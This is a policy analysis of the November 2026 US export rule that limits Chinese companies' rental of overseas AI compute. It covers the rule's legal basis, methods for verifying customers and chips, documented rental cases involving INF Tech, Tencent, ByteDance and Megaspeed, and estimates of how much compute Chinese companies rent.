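Section 744.24 is an end-use control, which means that whether a licence is required depends on what someone knows about how an item will be used. Renting out compute does not by itself require a licence. BIS wrote the section this way because the Export Control Reform Act gives it power over exports, reexports and transfers of items, and it decided in 2009 that renting out computing capacity was a service outside its regulations. BIS already had end-use controls for weapons. For example, a company that sells ordinary laboratory equipment needs a licence if it knows that the buyer will use the equipment to make chemical weapons.

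This method let BIS restrict rentals without abandoning its earlier position. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the new rule does not "entirely upend" that position but materially narrows it. A provider can still rent compute below the threshold to a Chinese company, and the rental does not count as an export.

The method is most open to challenge when the chips stay where they are. A change of end use or end user counts as a transfer, so BIS can treat the Johor operator's additional rental as one even though no chip moves. An operator could reply that it used the chips to serve paying customers before and still does. BIS's best answer is that the rule itself makes providing significant compute to a Chinese company a separate end use.

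BIS would have to apply that answer narrowly, because the five-country requirement also covers transfers within Malaysia. If every new customer changed a chip's end use or end user, a Malaysian provider would need a licence each time it rented chips to a local bank. Nothing in the rule's introduction suggests that BIS intended this.

Morrison Foerster report that in the new rule BIS also deleted entry 4E091, the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights. The new rule limits the size of the cluster but doesn't restrict what the customer does with the finished model. If a Chinese company trains a model on 700 rented H100s in Johor, or on a larger cluster whose provider has a licence, it no longer needs permission under 4E091 to download the weights.

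The rule also covers companies that design their own chips and have them made in other countries. BIS narrowed the ways factories can show that such chips fall outside the strictest controls, depending on where the designer or its parent is based. A restricted company that can no longer rent enough Nvidia chips will therefore also find it harder to have substitutes made abroad.

### Were earlier rentals lawful?

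The law firm Morrison Foerster disputes several of BIS's statements about data centres that served Chinese companies before the rule. The older headquarters test can be read in different ways because it applies to chips that are "for" a Chinese company.

Suppose a Jakarta provider bought 1,000 H100s in 2025 to rent to a company in Shanghai. If the chips were "for" the Shanghai company, the seller needed a licence and broke the law by shipping without one. If they were "for" the provider, which owned and ran them, the seller needed no licence under the test. The reasoning in BIS's 2009 opinion supports the second reading.

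The provider could also argue from BIS's own description of the new section, § 744.24, that the existing test did not cover chips rented to Chinese companies. BIS calls the section "a logical extension of existing controls" and describes the existing test as covering chips for Chinese companies. If that test had already covered rented chips, BIS would have had less to extend. A defender of BIS could answer that an agency may write a new section to state an existing duty more clearly, and that the threshold and the recommender exemption narrowed the duty in some respects.

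BIS's guidance of May 2026 let "bona fide" data-centre operators keep using their chips for the time being. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) interprets this permission as covering data centres that may have received chips without a valid licence. But Holland & Knight (2026) point out that BIS did not define a bona fide operator or say how long the permission would last.

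The dispute makes the 90-day period risky for providers. To get a licence by 17 February 2027, a provider has to tell BIS about its existing rentals to Chinese companies, and BIS may treat the original delivery of the chips as a violation. If the provider does not apply, it has to cut those rentals below the threshold or risk losing its supply of American chips.

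## Can providers and regulators tell who is using the chips?

A cloud provider can usually tell how many chips each account uses and where they are, but its ordinary records may not show who owns the customer or who else uses the account. To know whether it needs a licence under the November 2026 rule, a provider abroad has to find out which customers have a Chinese parent and add up the compute they get, including through resellers. BIS has to be able to check the provider's conclusion, mostly from records that foreign companies hold.

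### Who owns the customer

In 2021 the US Commerce Department asked how cloud providers identify their customers. Commenters replied that providers collected no uniform set of data before opening an account, but normally required an email address and a payment method, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed know-your-customer rule. These answers cover the whole cloud market, including people who rent one small server. But a company that wants hundreds of AI chips will usually negotiate a contract, so the provider will also have its legal name, business address and bank details.

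These records identify the company that signed the contract, but not its parent. To apply the headquarters test, the provider has to trace the customer's ownership up to its ultimate parent, using company registers and whatever the customer discloses. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) write that chip exporters typically collect a buyer's name, address, incorporation date, declared affiliations and financial statements. For high-risk sales, they propose adding parent companies, shareholding percentages, beneficial owners and directors. Specialised software can search public filings for this information, but it can miss a hidden owner if its data are incomplete or out of date.

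Exporters also check buyers against government lists of restricted parties. These checks help less under the November 2026 rule, because it covers Chinese companies whether or not they are on a list. A provider that finds no match still has to determine where the buyer's parent company is based.

Avellar and Grunewald consider ownership checks useful before a sale but unsuitable for continuous monitoring. A rental can last for years, and a Chinese company might buy the customer in that time, so the provider would have to repeat the check.

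Chip exporters, from which BIS also requires due diligence, usually know even less about a data centre's customers.

### How much compute the customer gets

Providers charge for use, so they already record much of what a regulator would want to know about how much computing customers use. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) lists chip type, network layout, power draw and chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip used for one hour). Ansari rates these records as usable for monitoring now, but limited because each provider has only its own.

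The November threshold of 12 million TPP limits capacity at any one moment, so a provider cannot apply it using only total chip-hours, which measure use over time. The provider also needs its allocation logs, which show how many chips each account had at any given time.

Those logs identify accounts, and an account may belong to a reseller. If a reseller rents 5,000 H100s and divides them among 40 customers, the provider may see one account with 5,000 chips. It would have to ask the reseller whether any customer has a Chinese parent company and how many chips that customer uses. The owner of the building may know even less. Some owners only supply space and power to a cloud company that brings its own chips, so they can measure the electricity without knowing who is using the machines.

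A provider that relies on the exemption for recommender systems also has to know what the chips are doing. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. But those tests distinguished AI training from other computing, while the exemption requires a provider to distinguish recommender systems, which developers also train, from other AI models. Researchers have not systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work.

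### Where the chips are

An operator needs an inventory of its machines to maintain them, so it should know where each chip is. BIS generally doesn't have that inventory. According to Avellar and Grunewald, licence applications and export filings record cumulative shipments, not what a building contains today. The general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, though validated end users must keep them and report twice a year. Foreign governments may not have the information either, as Malaysia's trade minister has acknowledged.

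Under the November rule, BIS also has to know which data centres are linked, because it adds up the compute that linked centres supply. Inspectors need to see how the operator has connected its sites and how it moves work between them, which they cannot learn by counting the chips in each building.

### The know-your-customer rule proposed in 2024

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. It wanted to stop hackers from renting American servers, using them for attacks and moving to other servers before investigators could find them. A January 2021 executive order had called for these checks. Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, added checks by foreign resellers and reports on the training of large AI models.

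Under the proposal, each provider would have had to:

- collect every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and the internet addresses used to reach the account
- verify the identity of foreign customers and of their foreign beneficial owners
- set out in writing what it would do if it could not verify a customer, including when it would refuse or close an account
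- keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it
- certify its procedures to the department every year and state how often verification had failed.

A beneficial owner was a person who owned at least 25 per cent of the customer or had substantial control over it. The test in the November 2026 rule is instead where the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. A provider could have recorded the names of everyone who controlled a Singapore company and still have needed to find out whether its ultimate parent was in China.

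Foreign resellers would have had to run similar checks. An American provider with evidence that a reseller was not doing so would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security could not estimate how many foreign resellers there were, because providers treat that information as confidential. It estimated that between 25 and 1,837 American companies would be affected. The higher figure included every telecommunications reseller in the country, although the department thought most of them would not be affected.

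A provider would also have had to file a report within 15 days when it knew that a foreign customer's transaction could result in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would have listed the customer and its owners, the expected start and end dates, the estimated number of operations, the type of chip and how the customer protected the model's weights. The department left the technical definition of such a model to later notices. Running a finished model did not require a report, so a Chinese company could have rented chips to run a chatbot without being reported.

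In one of the department's examples, an American company invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in cloud credits. The company would have had to report the deal if it had reason to believe that the developer would use the credits to train a model of this kind. The duty could therefore have applied before training began, and even if the customer paid no cash for the compute.

The proposal would have covered many rentals that the November 2026 rule does not, because it would have applied to American providers' data centres in the United States, which § 744.24 generally doesn't cover. But it excluded American providers' foreign subsidiaries and would have reached other foreign companies only as resellers, so a Malaysian company renting out its own chips in Johor would have had no duty under it.

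The proposal also contained no general ban on Chinese customers. The Commerce Secretary could have restricted accounts from a particular country or person, but only after finding a link to malicious cyber activity. For most customers, providers would have had to verify the customer's identity and, in some cases, file a report.

### Objections to the proposal, and its status

Some commenters in 2021 said that identity checks would not work because hackers were skilled enough to avoid them. That objection is stronger for the small servers used in cyberattacks than for large AI clusters. A hacker may need a server for a few days and can then abandon it. A developer training a large model needs many chips for weeks or months, which gives the provider more time to check who the customer is and more reason to spend money doing so.

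Commenters also warned that restrictions on particular countries or people could drive foreign customers to providers based outside the United States. The November 2026 rule reduces this problem for AI chips because it also applies to foreign providers that use American chips. Most commenters expected the identity checks to be costly. Others wanted to be sure that the checks would comply with privacy laws in Europe and California.

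After the department published its full proposal, Microsoft asked it to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*). The i2Coalition, a trade group whose members are mostly small and medium-sized businesses, also submitted comments (*Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition*, 2024). The department proposed to let American resellers adopt a larger provider's procedures, and to exempt providers that had approved programmes for preventing abuse.

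The Department of Commerce had not finalized the proposal by March 2025. President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110 that January, which removed the basis for both the training reports and the duties on foreign resellers. The revocation did not affect the January 2021 order, which was the basis for the main identity checks.

Ansari argues that Executive Order 14110 showed that reporting by cloud providers is workable. But the order only directed the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring reports on foreign customers, so it provides little evidence of how well such reporting would work.

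### Ten ways to check

Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that BIS, exporters or independent auditors could start using within about a year. Their paper, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in August 2026 and reissued in September, rates ten of these methods by how established they are. "Established" methods are already used for export controls or in similar systems, "relatively established" ones need some adaptation, and "novel" ones are not yet in use.

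| Method | What it checks | Readiness | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Location | Relatively established | Low |
| On-site inspection | Location | Established | High |
| Video inspection, mainly with fixed cameras | Location | Relatively established | Medium |
| Live video tour directed by an auditor | Location | Relatively established | Medium |
| Asking owners to return randomly chosen chips | Location | Novel | High |
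| Timing signals between chips and known servers | Location | Novel | High |
| Enhanced know-your-customer checks | Customer | Established | Medium |
| Independent audits of those checks | Customer | Relatively established | Medium |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Use | Relatively established | Low |
| Auditing the compute supplied to each customer | Amount | Novel | Medium |

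The three methods rated "high" all check location. Methods for checking the customer, the use or the amount of compute are rated "medium" at best, which means that a sophisticated company could evade them.

The ratings are the authors' judgements, not test results, and some look generous. A "high" rating is meant for methods that are difficult to evade, even for state-backed organisations. But the paper describes ways to mislead the timing method and reports a case in which suspects allegedly deceived inspectors. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China. They alleged that non-working copies of servers stood in for equipment already sent there.

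The timing method works because a signal takes longer to travel a greater distance. A server at a known location contacts a chip, which identifies itself with a built-in cryptographic key. The delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. Developers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is working on its own. The paper puts the cost at less than $1 million for the chip software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers. The method works only after an operator has installed and connected the chip.

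The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exported AI chips to have some means of verifying their location. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026.

Random returns would require an owner to send a specified chip to a nearby American embassy or trade office within perhaps 24 to 48 hours. The authors expect little disruption, because data centres already replace faulty chips. But BIS would first need a central register of chips and their owners, and the embassies would need secure storage and trained staff.

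The audit of compute supplied comes closest to what the November 2026 rule requires. For each customer, a provider would multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the time they ran and the proportion of their capacity in use. Twice a year, it would report the total number of operations, with allocation logs and bills as evidence. That total would help identify a large training run. But to apply the November threshold, auditors would have to use the logs to find each customer's highest level of access.

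Meters inside the chips could eventually provide a more independent record. Ansari says H100s already contain counters for operations, but they were designed for debugging, not to resist tampering. One estimate Ansari cites is that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become sufficiently widespread. Even an accurate meter would not identify the customer's parent company, because it would only count operations.

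### Why the threshold is harder to check than a number of chips

An inspector can check that a building contains 4,000 H100s by comparing the owner's inventory with the machines and testing a sample, without knowing who is renting the chips. Checking the threshold in the November rule takes more information, even when everyone is honest.

Suppose the Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company gets compute from three linked data centres in Malaysia. It rents 300 H100s directly at one site, 250 H100s through a reseller at another, and 100 B200s at the third. The rentals come to about 4.7, 4.0 and 3.6 million TPP. Each is less than half the threshold, but together they total about 12.3 million.

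An inspector who counted the machines at all three sites could find that the total matches the operator's inventory exactly. To discover that the operator needs a licence, the inspector would have to find the subsidiary among the reseller's customers, trace its parent, and get evidence that the sites are linked and that the three rentals overlap. If BIS adds separate Chinese customers together, as Morrison Foerster's summary suggests, the inspector would have to do this for every customer with a Chinese parent.

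The rule does not add up rentals from unconnected data centres, so each provider can apply it using information about its own sites and resellers. But no single provider can tell how much compute a customer is getting in total, and customers who split their orders or hide their ownership make this even harder to establish. Avellar and Grunewald think audits of compute would probably need a system for providers to share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

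### What BIS can check itself

Avellar and Grunewald wrote that, as of July 2026, BIS was struggling to carry out even its existing checks, largely because of a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration had requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2027, which the authors thought would not fully close the gap. The request covers the whole bureau, so it does not show how many inspectors BIS could send to data centres abroad. Bureaucracy Times also questioned whether the bureau had the capacity to enforce the November rule.

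On-site inspections could require a lot of work. Malaysia alone has 117 approved data-centre projects. If developers built them all, inspecting each one once a year would mean more than two visits a week. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend saving on-site inspections for high-risk exports and cases where cheaper checks have found a problem.

They suggest that BIS accredit private auditors to do much of the other work, but no accreditation system exists yet. Auditors would add staff but would still need reliable records. The authors acknowledge that most of their methods depend to some degree on documents or other material that the exporter or the chip's owner provides and could falsify.

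BIS also has less power abroad than at home. It can impose civil penalties on foreign companies by itself, but criminal cases require an indictment by the Justice Department and often extradition. Once a foreign company owns the chips, tracking them may require access to its records and premises. Avellar and Grunewald say this may be impractical without formal cooperation between the two governments.

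### Auditing a location share

A limit on the share of a provider's chips in each country would be easier to audit, because BIS would need the provider's inventory for each country but no information about customers. BIS could use the location methods to check a sample of the inventory. Chips also tend to stay in one place, so an inventory taken twice a year would remain fairly accurate, whereas a provider can give a different customer access to the same chips without moving them.

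The audit would still have to cover chips at home, because a provider could make its foreign share look smaller by overstating its total. Suppose a provider with 70,000 H100s in Malaysia reported 1,000,000 worldwide but owned only 800,000. Its share in Malaysia would be almost 9 per cent, not the 7 per cent it reported. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, at least three-quarters of a provider's chips would have been in the United States and allied countries, where inspectors would probably have had easier access.

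If the total was correct, the audit would confirm that the provider had 7 per cent of its chips in Malaysia. BIS would still need the rental records to find out whether a company in Beijing was using those chips.

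## How much overseas compute have Chinese companies rented?

Nobody outside the cloud industry knows the total, and each provider knows only its own part. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from spring 2026, estimates it at the equivalent of 600,000 to 1.8 million H100s, with a median of about one million. The rentals with reported chip counts add up to nearly 140,000 H100s. All of these rentals began or were agreed before the November 2026 rule, when renting to a Chinese company was generally lawful.

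### INF Tech in Jakarta

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, rented about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. The Wall Street Journal traced the deal in November 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarises its report. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a US server maker, which sold 32 racks of 72 chips each, or 2,304 chips, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. By October 2025 the servers were at Indosat's site in Jakarta.

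According to the Journal's sources, Aivres found Indosat a customer, the Shanghai company INF Tech, before Indosat bought the chips. Lawyers considered the deal legal, but the timing matters on the stricter reading of the headquarters test, under which a seller would have needed a licence for chips that were "for" a Shanghai company.

INF Tech's founder heads the AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai, and representatives of the university reportedly took part in the negotiations. INF Tech told the Journal that it does no research with military applications and complies with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive said that American and Chinese customers are subject to the same regulation.

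The text of the AI Diffusion Rule did not prohibit the deal, although Tom's Hardware writes that the rule would have prevented it. Indosat's supplier would have needed an ordinary licence, and the chips would have used about a tenth of Indonesia's allocation. BIS would then have had to decide whether to attach a condition on renting out the chips.

Tan considers 2,300 Blackwell chips enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, the chips would take about a year and a half to perform 10^26 operations, and just under four months to perform as many as GPT-4's training required.

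### Tencent's reported contracts with Datasection

The best documentation comes from Datasection, a Tokyo-listed company known until recently for data analytics. Its *Notice Regarding Receipt of Large-Scale Order* (2025) announced in July that a customer would use 5,000 B200s in Osaka for three years, at $135 million a year. In October the same customer ordered capacity in Sydney for $800 million over three years. The two contracts total about $1.2 billion, the figure the press later reported.

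By December, Datasection had changed the Sydney chips to the newer B300, and it bought 10,000 of them (Datasection, 2025), though press accounts often describe the deal as 15,000 B200s. Datasection raised the price to $891 million, plus $74 million to set up a cluster for this customer alone (*Notice Regarding Large-Scale Order*, 2025). That works out at about $3.40 per chip per hour excluding the set-up fee, compared with $3.10 in Osaka.

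The filings establish the chips and prices, but Datasection identifies the customer only as one of the world's largest cloud service providers. Reports that the customer is Tencent, the Chinese internet company, depend on anonymous sources. The Financial Times cited people familiar with the matter, as quoted in Zuhair's *China's Tencent Gains Access to the "Banned" NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 AI Chips*. Barron's also had a source who named Tencent, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. Asianet News' article of the same title reports that Datasection's chief executive, when asked, replied "I don't say yes; I don't say no".

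Datasection deals with NowNaw Japan, a Tokyo company with share capital of 10 million yen (about $70,000), and has no direct contract with the customer either. Anyone who checked only Datasection's immediate customer would have found a small Japanese business.

The contracts also do not show that the chips are running. Datasection's *Notice Regarding Progress of Previously Disclosed Matter* (2026) reports a delay to full operation of its projects in Japan, Australia and Thailand, which had been due to begin in stages from July 2026. The plans had also changed by then. w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026) describes the first Japanese project as using B300 chips in Inzai, near Tokyo.

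In the meantime, the customer asked for more capacity early, and from September 2025 Datasection supplied it with other chips, in machines owned by an unnamed overseas company. This service brought in an average of $33.2 million a month between January and March 2026, which would rent about 14,700 B200s at the Osaka price. The $1.2 billion excludes this rental, which has the clearest evidence of actual use.

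In August 2026 Datasection withdrew from that service, effective from 1 April, and accepted a $35 million fee from NowNaw for arranging and referring the business. The fee reflected 18 months of expected profit. This suggests that the customer may have kept using the chips without Datasection, but the filing does not confirm it.

### ByteDance, Alibaba and the state-linked organisations

The largest single rental with a reported number of chips is in Malaysia. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cites reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was using about 36,000 B200 chips there through Aolani Cloud. The project was worth more than $2.5 billion, about 25 times as much as Aolani's hardware before the deal, which was reportedly worth about $100 million.

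A cluster of that size could perform 10^26 operations in about five weeks. Tan doubted that any single customer rented enough to matter. INF Tech's 2,300 chips support that doubt, but if the reports are right, ByteDance's 36,000 do not. ByteDance also has a cluster in Johor with the American provider Oracle. ChinaTalk treats that cluster as the biggest uncertainty in its estimate because the cluster's size is unconfirmed.

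The House committee says Alibaba was reportedly training its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centres. TechSpot says such offshore clusters typically use chips from Nvidia's H100 and A100 families. Neither source gives a number of chips, a price or a contract, so Alibaba's use cannot be converted into TPP. It probably still exceeded the November threshold, because a cluster below that threshold would take too long to train a leading model.

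Some Chinese developers have flown suitcases of hard drives to countries where they could train on American chips, according to OODAloop's summary of another Wall Street Journal report. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese developers have also negotiated for systems in Southeast Asia and the Middle East based on Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

There is much less evidence about state bodies. Tan writes that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities "have sought access" to restricted US technologies through cloud services in third countries, but does not name them or say how much compute they wanted. They may not have received access, so this shows demand from the state sector but does not help estimate how many chips were rented.

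### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, bought more chips than any provider described above, but investigators suspect that some of them went to China. A Chinese customer using a Megaspeed chip in Malaysia over a network would be renting it, whereas shipping the chip to China without a licence would be smuggling, which was illegal long before the November rule.

Megaspeed's purchases are the best-documented part of the case. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, cites reports that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, from 2023 to November 2025. By comparison, Grunewald says only about 40,000 H200s have been delivered to mainland China since December 2025, when Washington began to permit such sales.

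Grunewald says that Megaspeed bought the servers to rent them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, says only that the company is suspected of selling remote access to Chinese customers. Neither says how many chips those customers rented.

Whether the rentals were lawful depends partly on who controls Megaspeed. If its parent company is Chinese, the headquarters test applied to every advanced chip Megaspeed bought. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. New York Times reporters who visited the Singapore office in 2025 found two employees and were told that most directors were based in China. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, says the ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. None of this proves that the parent is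 Chinese.

The suspicion of smuggling comes largely from an audit. In late 2025 Nvidia looked for Megaspeed's chips at the US government's request and found about 86,000, but not the other 50,000. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. Megaspeed has categorically denied smuggling. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had "counted every one", according to *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026).

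If Nvidia's answer is correct, Megaspeed may have been renting out far fewer than 136,000 chips, because chips in a warehouse are not serving customers.

In November 2026, Nvidia's board opened an investigation after Jensen Huang admitted an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him. US intelligence officials reportedly believe that she worked for Chinese intelligence. China denies this, and *What Is Megaspeed?* (2026) notes that the allegations have not been publicly proven. Nvidia says it has no reason to believe that anyone compromised its secrets or US national security. The allegations may help explain how Megaspeed obtained its chips, but they don't show how many it rented out.

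Accounts conflict on when and why Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed. Nvidia says it banned sales and shipments in June 2025. Jensen Huang said the reason was resistance to inspections, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). But Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports that Nvidia's top lawyer had told a White House official that the reason was bad publicity about Alice Huang. In November 2025, Nvidia also said it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and was told no.

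Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s, worth about $787 million, that month. The records show that chips arrived after the stated ban, but not who sold them or when Megaspeed ordered them.

*US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Justice Department has opened a criminal inquiry. Neither the inquiry nor Megaspeed's Entity List designation shows how much compute Chinese customers rented from the company.

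### The cases measured against the threshold

The table converts the reported chip numbers into TPP and compares them with the 12 million TPP threshold in the November 2026 rule. It counts INF Tech's GB200s as B200s and the B300s as GB300s, so those figures are approximate.

| Customer and place | Chips | TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Jakarta | 2,304 GB200s | 83 million | 7 |
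| Reportedly Tencent, Osaka (original plan) | 5,000 B200s | 180 million | 15 |
| Reportedly Tencent, Sydney | 10,000 B300s | 600 million | 50 |
| Reportedly ByteDance, Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | 1,300 million | 108 |
| All Megaspeed's imports, if they were H100s | 136,000 | 2,150 million | 179 |

Even the smallest reported rental is well above the threshold. Smaller rentals may go unreported, because journalists have little reason to investigate a rental of 200 chips.

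The first four rows add up to the equivalent of nearly 140,000 H100s, or about 13 per cent of ChinaTalk's median estimate. Including every chip that Megaspeed imported would raise the share to about a quarter. The rest of the estimate depends on clusters of unconfirmed size and on unreported rentals.

The cases give more detail about how much compute Chinese companies rented than about how they use it. ByteDance and Alibaba reportedly use it to train their most advanced models, while running much of their less demanding work on Chinese-made chips at home. None of these accounts documents military use. But Tan notes that cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, so contracts and trade records would be unlikely to show it.

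### Estimates of the total

ChinaTalk counted the compute available to Chinese companies from four sources. It measured chips in H100-equivalents, by comparing their peak speeds with an H100's.

| Source of compute | Median, in H100-equivalents | Range | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 36% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 32% |
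| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 16% |

The rental figure comes from a Monte Carlo simulation. For each known or suspected cluster, the simulation repeatedly drew a random size from a range based on tender documents and other reports, then added up the sizes. It also included a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. The resulting range shows how uncertain these assumptions are, and it would be wrong if the multiplier were wrong. If the other three medians are correct, rentals make up between a quarter and a half of the total.

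ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use the rented chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That is hard to reconcile with the reports about Qwen. During training, chips mainly exchange data with others in the same cluster, and a developer can send the training data in advance or carry it on a hard drive. A more serious obstacle is that the chips are scattered among many data centres, and it is difficult to train one model across distant sites. A reader who commented on the article suggested that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are another obstacle.

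For the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need for their workloads. Corvino had not seen the first result but also arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The match supports the total, but not any particular split between rented, smuggled and other chips. Corvino conceded that both estimates might be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

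*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) sets an upper and a lower bound on the compute Chinese companies have rented. For the upper bound, King started with the about 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that do not rent out compute left about 16 million. Subtracting what leading American AI developers use left 11 million, and further adjustments to the remaining buyers reduced this to an upper bound of 9 million. Chinese companies could have rented that much only if nobody else had rented any of it.

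King's lower bound of 670,000 comes from rentals reported by journalists and others, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it if those reports are accurate. The lower bound is about two-thirds of ChinaTalk's median and falls within ChinaTalk's range. Both estimates rely on press reports and would share any errors in them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

King calculates that the million chips in ChinaTalk's estimate would increase China's compute by at least 80 per cent. Using ChinaTalk's figures, the increase is about 75 per cent over the chips that Chinese companies made or bought legally, or 56 per cent if the baseline also includes smuggled chips. Grunewald concludes that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Using ChinaTalk's median estimates, their combined share is 52 per cent.

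Estimates of smuggling also vary. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Using that median in the table would reduce the rented share only slightly, to 34 per cent. Double counting is a larger problem. If Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips went to China, a researcher could count them both as smuggled chips and as rental capacity in Malaysia.

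Other published figures leave out rentals. Epoch AI estimates that about 10 per cent of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in China, but that share excludes chips in Johor, even if ByteDance uses them full-time. Epoch's separate estimates of who owns AI chips also exclude overseas compute that Chinese companies rent (Epoch AI).

### Rental inside the United States

None of the cases above involves a data centre in the United States, although Chinese companies could lawfully rent chips there too. Tan thinks some probably do, but says that much less information is available. Tan attributes the lack of known cases to Chinese companies preferring data centres in other countries, where the US government has less legal and practical ability to collect intelligence.

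American providers could supply better figures. ChinaTalk asked the four largest providers what percentage of their compute serves companies with headquarters in China, and none would answer. King was not aware of any provider that shares such a figure with the US government. By King's count, American companies own about 80 per cent of the world's advanced AI compute. If they rented one per cent of their 16 million H100-equivalents to Chinese customers, that would be 160,000, more than all the rentals with reported chip numbers combined.

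## Have the rules reduced that use?

Nobody has yet measured a fall in the number of chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The shares in the AI Diffusion Rule never applied, so they could not have caused one. By early December, the November 2026 rule had been in force for just over two weeks and had already held up new projects in Southeast Asia. Data centres already serving Chinese companies before the rule, however, have until about 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

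### January to May 2025

For about four months, providers had reason to expect they would have to stay within the shares. A provider close to 7 per cent in Malaysia might have postponed a data centre there or ordered more chips for Texas. Nobody appears to have published a count of projects that providers moved or delayed for this reason.

Such a count would be hard to interpret. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis from early 2025, said the rule's ratios and caps "defy market logic in some cases" and expected the new administration to revise them. A provider that also expected revisions had good reason to wait before moving anything. DeepSeek released its R1 model a week after officials announced the rule, and charged about 4 per cent of what OpenAI charged for a comparable model. Some investors began to doubt that developers would need so many chips. A provider that shelved a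 Malaysian project in February 2025 could have been reacting to the rule's limits, to R1 or to something else.

Changed building plans would also say little about Chinese customers, because a provider could meet every share while renting chips to them.

### The first weeks of the November rule

The clearest change so far is in server deliveries. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). Dell and Supermicro then told buyers that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship. The newspaper's sources did not know whether the halt was temporary.

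The halt affects buyers whether or not they have Chinese customers. A Malaysian bank waiting for servers is in the same position as an operator that planned to rent them to ByteDance. The licence requirement for the five countries is therefore the likely cause, so the halt is weak evidence about the effect of § 744.24, the part of the rule that concerns Chinese customers.

Lenders have reacted more specifically to Chinese customers. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026), from the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI, cites the Financial Times on a halt to about $500 million in loans to Aolani, ByteDance's provider in Malaysia. This is probably the same deal. At the price Indosat paid for its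 Blackwell servers in Jakarta, $480 million would buy about 11,000 chips. ByteDance was not yet using these chips, so the pause slows the growth of its rented compute but doesn't reduce what it already has.

Some operators that signed Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. CNBC found more Nvidia chips listed for resale since BIS announced the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Neither account gives the number of chips sold or says who bought them.

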